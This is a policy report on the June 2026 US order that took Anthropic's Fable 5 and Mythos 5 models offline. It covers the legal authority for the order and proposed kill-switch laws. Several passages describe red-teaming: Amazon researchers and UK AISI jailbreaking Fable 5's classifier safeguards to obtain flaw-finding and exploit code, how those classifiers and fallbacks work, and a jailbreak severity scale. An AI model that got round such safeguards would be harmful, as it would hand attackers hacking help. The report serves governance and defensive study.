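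METR's study of one question at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Studying four risks at each of ten companies in the same depth would take about 1,100. A team of 36 has roughly 1,600 person-weeks in a year after holidays, so these studies would take up about two-thirds of its time, leaving the rest for other work such as reading compliance documents and investigating incidents. Outside experts could help, but few people have the skills and many of them have worked for the developers.

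California has a different staffing problem. Its Office of Emergency Services mainly responds to fires, floods and earthquakes. The office can log an incident report without specialists, but judging whether a developer has left something out requires people who understand how models fail.

The third sign is that companies publish the required disclosures but include little useful information. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded most of the summaries it found C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many companies wrote that they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a publisher could not tell whether its pages were included. None listed the websites it had crawled itself,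 although the official template asks for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer.

These summaries mainly concern copyright, and the grades come from a preliminary review by critics of the companies. But safety documents can fail in the same way. A company might write in its framework that it "may" delay a release if tests show "significant" risk, which no result could contradict. An official can test such a document by asking what the company would have to do to break its promise. If nothing would break it, the company has disclosed nothing that the authority can enforce.

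The EU has the power to check such statements. The open letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The AI Office could begin by rerunning a few published tests on the models themselves. California and New York cannot do the same under the laws they have described as transparency measures, unless a developer agrees to give them access.

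## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. The letter came seven weeks before the European Commission gained the power to have a model withdrawn.

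| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that his researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations |
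| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The release and Amazon's report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything that looks like help with hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, then handles the blocked request. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them should not reach anything dangerous.

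Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic reported in its launch document that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

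Officials already distrusted Anthropic. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A second dispute concerned access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

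Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. While stress-testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a way to make it identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled for another purpose, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

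### The letter and the shutdown

At 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, a government caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", a source at the company told Axios. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, which binds a single company, and covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

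The order let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A provider can block requests from abroad, but it cannot tell from an internet address or a credit card whether an engineer in California is a US citizen. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to come down altogether, and Lutnick said this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

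### What users, staff and cloud customers lost

GitHub suspended Fable 5 the same day in all versions of Copilot, its programming assistant (GitHub, 2026). The assistant at GitLab, a competing service, returned errors to anyone who had selected Fable 5 until engineers removed the model, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Users of both services could switch to another model, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers probably depended on it. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

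Even so, the shutdown exposed a gap in many contracts. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) points out that customers usually get credits for short outages and may be able to end the contract after a long one, but that an 18-day outage falls between the two. It advises customers to negotiate terms for government-ordered shutdowns, such as requiring the provider to notify them and help them move to another model.

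Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's two most capable models, which many of them needed for their work. Companies in the Glasswing programme lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through the programme earlier that month.

The political effect was greatest in Europe. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions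 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Allied users had lost the models without warning, and no one had asked their governments, so these reactions did not depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave nobody abilities they couldn't already get from other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

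Reproducing Amazon's examples on other models is good evidence that the examples were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because it does not show what else the technique could have got out of Fable 5. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and its first description, on June 12, was incomplete. It described a request to read some code and fix the flaws, but did not mention that the model had written exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged in its June 30 post. Developing exploits is on the list of high-risk tasks that Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse.

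Officials probably judged the risk by what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, any hole in Fable 5's safeguards is serious because it could expose the underlying model's exceptional hacking skills. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* went further and reported that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denied this. It later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the Fox report. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

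### What officials said about the decision

Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen.

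Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Sources close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said the first call included no details of the problem. They also rejected an official's claim that Amodei had been unreachable at a wellness retreat, saying executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Despite these contradictions, the accounts agree that officials wanted the models down on June 12 and that Anthropic argued a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. They also agree that Anthropic had heard about the technical problem from Amazon before then, but had no notice that the government considered it a reason for a shutdown. The letter came only about four hours after the 1 p.m. call.

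In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI. He neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had called. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

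Kessler's account is partly plausible, because the government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and the NSA already had concerns. But officials had only about a day to assess Amazon's finding. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it ran them before the letter. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

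The White House may also have had a second reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had not raised it in their conversations with the company. The suspicion would help explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, though. Amazon's report was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and relied mainly on a restricted list of users.

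### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but the talks stalled two days later. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic then tried to show that it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes insufficient and asked for more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists, and the heads of the agencies involved gradually gave their approval.

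Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could check every organisation on a short list. It could not check all of Fable 5's users, so their access depended entirely on the safeguards.

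On June 30 Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and withdrawn the controls (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the cloud companies' services later. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

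### The terms of the return

The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. At a block rate of exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore also monitors accounts for repeated attempts and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate.

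The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how often this happens, so customers cannot tell how much less useful the model became. Some of the harmless requests it flags come from defenders, whose questions about security flaws can look much like an attacker's.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
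- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of this limits who can use Fable 5 by nationality. The government had barred every foreigner from using the model on June 12, yet it returned to users around the world on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Officials evidently cared about the safeguards and Anthropic's willingness to cooperate, and used the nationality rule to force a shutdown.

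Lutnick's June 30 letter lists Anthropic's three commitments in general terms: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

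### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no practical importance) to CJS-4 (critical). It is roughly exponential, with each level several times as serious as the one below.

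An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the results, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. If the first measure, capability gain, is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, and the assessor can assign a higher one, for instance if no fix is likely soon.

The table scores the June jailbreak on this scale twice, first using Anthropic's account and then the one officials gave Fox Business. The scores are illustrative, as neither side has published any.

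| Measure | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 out of 4, because weaker models found the same flaws | 3 out of 4, because it opened hacking abilities that no other public model had |
| Breadth: how many kinds of task or target it works on | Low, because it found a few simple flaws | High, because it opened the model's full cyber abilities |
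| Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Low, because the flaws were minor | High, because the model could do most of the work |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Medium, because several companies found a workaround within days | Medium, for the same reason |
| Result | CJS-0 | One of the upper levels |

The dispute is therefore mostly about capability gain, which testers can measure fairly quickly. They would give the same tasks to other public models, then use the jailbreak to test Fable 5 on harder tasks that those models cannot do. Anthropic had already begun the comparison with other models by the night of June 12. The harder tasks would have directly addressed the officials' fear.

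Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been very serious, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. This makes sense for a single case, but each powerful model that companies release raises the standard for "existing tools", so a jailbreak that would have alarmed officials in 2026 may score zero in 2027 even though it enables the same attack.

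Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the scale but raises two other problems. The companies whose models it rates are also writing it, and the article favors having an independent standards group take over. The scale also doesn't account for what a jailbroken model can access. The same technique is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS's proposed scale partly covers this by distinguishing between jailbreaks that work in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself.

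### Choices in any withdrawal

An authority has to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. Waiting for certainty is dangerous if attackers are already using a jailbreak, but acting on one company's report risks mistakes and abuse by competitors. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other developers' models and rate their severity. If this process had existed in June, Lutnick could have attached a result to his letter. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for this kind of evidence in a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They wanted to know who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem.

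How much notice to give depends on whether the harm has started. Ninety minutes may be too long if someone is using the model to attack a power grid. If researchers have privately reported a weakness, a day or two would let the developer check the finding and give customers time to switch models. News of the weakness could leak during that time and attackers could rush to use it, but an authority could reduce that risk by requiring closer monitoring in the meantime.

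The June order was also much broader than the problem that prompted it. CNAS lists several milder responses, such as fixing the individual jailbreak, strengthening the safeguards generally, or limiting access to verified users. Its most severe option is to end public access. The government could, for example, have told Anthropic to widen Fable 5's safety margin for two weeks, so that Opus 4.8 handled almost anything related to security. A clever jailbreak might still have got through, but customers using the model for medicine or law would have kept access. An order based on nationality is a poor substitute for any of these, because its real scope depends on whether the company can identify its users.

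Defenders need separate treatment because a shutdown takes away a tool they use to fix flaws, while attackers can turn to other models. The exemption for approved organisations came after two weeks, but the first letter could have included it, since the administration had already approved 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos. An authority that keeps such a list up to date can exempt defenders on the first day. It also needs to publish a standard for joining the list, or access will depend on a company's relations with officials.

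The conditions for return should be possible for a developer to meet and a tester to check. A demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely. Blocking a named technique at least 99% of the time is a workable condition if the testers also try variations on that technique and measure false alarms. The four House members asked what criteria the Commerce Department would use to restore access, how long this would take and who would decide. An authority could answer all three questions in the order itself and set a date when the order lapses unless officials renew it with fresh evidence.

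If companies stopped sharing bad news, that would be one sign of a badly run withdrawal. Amazon shared a security finding, which led to the shutdown of a product made by a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. Anthropic has since opened a channel through which researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and eventually publish them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks, and most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. If the channel receives many reports but few reach the government, officials will have reason to think that companies have learned to withhold them.

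Relations between Anthropic and the administration have improved. In September Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", and explained that the company had done what officials asked (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Other developers cannot learn much from Anthropic's example, because the detailed terms of its commitments to the Commerce Department are still not public.

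## The legal authority to stop a model

Lutnick used export law on June 12 because Congress has never given officials a general power to take an AI model offline. His letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a single company to get a licence when its products might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies.

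Mayer Brown considered two of the department's claims novel: that an AI model is itself a controlled item, and that giving someone access to it is an export. Even if both claims are right, the department still needs one of the two provisions to allow a worldwide licence requirement.

### Whether a model is an item

The first claim is the easiest for the government to defend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers almost every commodity, piece of software and technology in the United States, including those not on the control list. A model on a server in Virginia is probably software, technology or both.

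The legal treatment of model weights depends on whether they are technology or software. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify such an item. If the weights are software, they resemble object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, though giving them source code, the form that programmers write, can be.

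Lutnick did not rely on the Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights, which classed them as technology, and it would not have done what he wanted. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the country, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A release happens when that person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives the technology or source code in a conversation or message.

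A person who prompts Fable 5 sees none of its weights, design or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat prompting as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Under its advisory opinions on cloud services, using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website.

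A rule on "software keys" that BIS added in December 2024 could give the government some support. Under this rule, a key that lets a customer use a program needs a licence whenever exporting the program itself would need one. An API key also lets a customer use a program, but the program stays on the provider's computer. A court would have to decide whether BIS meant the rule to cover online services, which it had excluded for 15 years.

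Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa asks Fable 5, which is running in Virginia, to check some code:

1. She is a foreign person because she is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If she became a permanent resident, the order would no longer apply to her.
2. Nothing leaves the country, since the prompt and the answer travel only between Boston and Virginia. The only possible export is a deemed one.
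3. She does not receive the model. Unless access alone counts as a release, there is no deemed export of Fable 5.
4. She does receive the answer. If it contains source code or controlled technology, that could be a deemed export.
5. The law would treat that as an export to Canada, her country of citizenship. Canada is not among the countries in section 744.22, and most exports to it need no licence.

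The result depends heavily on what a person receives:

| Situation | What the person receives | How strong is the claim of an export? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer prompts Fable 5 from Boston | An answer, inside the United States | Weak, unless the answer itself contains controlled technology or source code |
| Her colleague prompts it from Toronto | An answer that crosses the border | Weak for the model, stronger for any software or technology in the answer |
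| A Canadian employee of Anthropic opens the weights in San Francisco | The model itself | Strong if weights are technology, weaker if they are object code |
| Anthropic sends the weights to a server in Toronto | The model itself, outside the United States | Very strong |

Lutnick's letter required a licence in all four situations.

### Whether the two provisions allow a worldwide bar

Section 744.22 applies to any item under the regulations, so the department did not need to put Fable 5 on the control list first. But its subject is narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires the bureau to find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

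The best argument for a worldwide order is that spies can use front companies or stolen accounts in any country. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives the government a factual basis for this fear, but it found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that is-informed letters normally concern particular customers, often Chinese buyers of chips.

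The provision also covers only "specific exports", an odd description of all foreign use of a model. Officials must refuse licence applications under it by default, which makes sense for a Chinese intelligence bureau but would have applied equally to a British hospital.

Section 4817 has no such list of countries, and it expressly allows interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required". However, under the text published by FindLaw, these controls apply to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. Kessler, the head of BIS, may be right that a letter under section 744.22 needs no review by other departments, but section 4817 has its own requirements.

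The department could reply that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments. It could also cite BIS's 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But that consultation covered broad categories, years before anyone had built a model like Fable 5, and BIS did not go on to identify AI models in general as a controlled technology.

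### The exception for published software

The regulations do not cover software that a company has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through subscriptions open to anyone. According to Harvard Law Review, this exception is a plausible defence for Anthropic because anyone could subscribe to Fable 5.

The exception seems to help little with Fable 5, because subscribers could get answers from the model but could not obtain it or pass it on. It would help even less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It fits open-weight models much better, because users can download and share them.

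Anthropic's better argument is that it never gave the model to its users. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the features that keep the model unpublished also prevent users from receiving it.

### The government's best arguments

One argument is that people with access to a model can gradually copy it through distillation. The fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so an ordinary per-customer usage limit might not have stopped them.

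Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough to make sharing a deemed export in the past, and it is a poor reason to stop the engineer in Boston from asking a single question.

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If the regulations cover equipment or software for cyberattacks, they may also cover information needed to develop or use it. Giving a foreign user working attack instructions clearly transfers information. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, including all their harmless answers. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban that broad, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards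 were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

Officials can also argue that they had to act quickly. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive, because the cautious course is to stop a possible export first and settle the technical merits later. Once a foreign intelligence service has a dangerous capability, nobody can take it back. Urgency is a good reason to send a letter instead of spending months writing a rule, but whether something is an export still depends on the statute and regulations.

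Congress's actions weaken the government's case. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in a statement, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026), that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter.

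The *Remote Access Security Act*, which only the U.S. House of Representatives has passed, would cover a foreign person who uses an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The engineer in Boston would then be covered because she connects to Virginia, without any elaborate theory of release. The bill is limited evidence of what current law means, because it has passed only one chamber and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt, but it is consistent with what BIS had told companies since 2009.

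The department probably lacked authority to bar ordinary foreign users from the models. It had a better case for controlling access to the weights, and perhaps to answers that contained working exploits. The November rule on rented computing has a stronger legal basis because it requires licences for shipments of physical chips.

### Legion's lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It had been building Fable 5 into its product, and its Canadian developers, who worked from Canada, lost access to the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit.

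Legion argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds that the company saw no export classification covering cloud access to a model. Arguments about the statute's limits mattered because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they made a poor decision.

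Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on these arguments. Legion's lawyers were from Spencer Fane, the firm that also published the critical analysis of the terms for Fable 5's return. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of them warned that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and a short-lived order can end before a judge has time to examine it.

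The four House members had raised many of the same legal questions in their June 18 letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether the department had followed the procedure in section 4817 and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other developers would receive similar letters and, if so, whether the department would first propose a public rule.

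Kessler's testimony suggests the department wants to keep the option open. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. The June 2 order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a developer that declines the voluntary review now has to consider a possible export order.

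### Emergency sanctions and the supply-chain designation

The US government could avoid the argument over what counts as an export by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can restrict many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review notes.

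But Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. A model's answers may also qualify, as Legion argued. The government could reply that the Treasury exempts only materials that already exist, whereas a model writes each answer on request.

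Section 4817 also forbids the Commerce Secretary from using it to control anything on IEEPA's list of exemptions. If a court decided that the exemptions covered access to Fable 5, one of Lutnick's two grounds would fail even though he had not used IEEPA. Section 744.22 does not have this limit.

The government had already used a different power against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and his department formally did so in March. The designation keeps a supplier's products out of certain defence work. It cannot withdraw a model from public use, but it can deter customers that also do business with the military.

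Anthropic sued in California and Washington. The law firm BCLP (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic's argument that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a second statute while it considered the case. Both cases were still in court in late June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

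This history makes it hard to rule out a political motive for the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. But less than two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so officials' concerns extended beyond Anthropic. A law that required officials to state their evidence and apply the same test to every developer would make their motives easier to judge.

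### Three designs for a stop power

Lawmakers and companies have proposed three replacements for an improvised export order. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on October 16, would require officials to go to court before acting. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban whole classes of system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act first and face review later.

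| | Court first: Anthropic's draft | Ban by class: Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Agency first: AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | Superintelligence, or a listed "precursor" trait | A serious incident that has already occurred |
| Proof | The government must convince a court | Officials must show that a system fits the definition | The Secretary must "determine" that an incident occurred, with no stated standard of proof |
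| Speed | Depends on how fast a judge can hear the case | The ban applies before anyone builds the system | The company must comply as soon as practicable |
| Review | Before the government can block the model | In court, when officials enforce the ban | By the Secretary within five days of a petition, and by an appeals court |
| Duration | A judge can set an end date | Until Congress changes the law | No end date |
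| Risk of political misuse | Lowest, because a judge sees the evidence first | Moderate, because vague definitions allow selective enforcement | Highest, because a cabinet member decides alone at first |

Anthropic's draft gives developers the most protection and resembles a proposal Amodei made in an essay shortly before the June order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his proposal for a power to block models that present unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, with safeguards against political favouritism.

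Forecast International suggests that Amazon could count as the third party in June and that the essay might weaken Anthropic's position in court. But Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and sold its models, and the letter contained none of the safeguards Amodei wanted.

American judges can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one, and can examine classified evidence in private, so requiring a court's approval need not take weeks. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because officials might be able to show that a model would help terrorists make a pathogen, but not that anyone was about to use it. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic also promised to rewrite a clause overriding state laws,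 which it said was "not precise enough".

A ban removes the need to catch a dangerous model in time, and developers know about it before they spend money on training. It suits a danger that might be irreversible once the system exists. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Defining the forbidden systems is difficult. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. If every large developer were breaking the law, officials could choose which one to prosecute.

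One of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This ban is easier to explain, but developers already use AI throughout their research, so the law would have to specify how much of that work a model may do before it counts as building its successor.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down those systems. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order steps in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the weights and warn users, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress.

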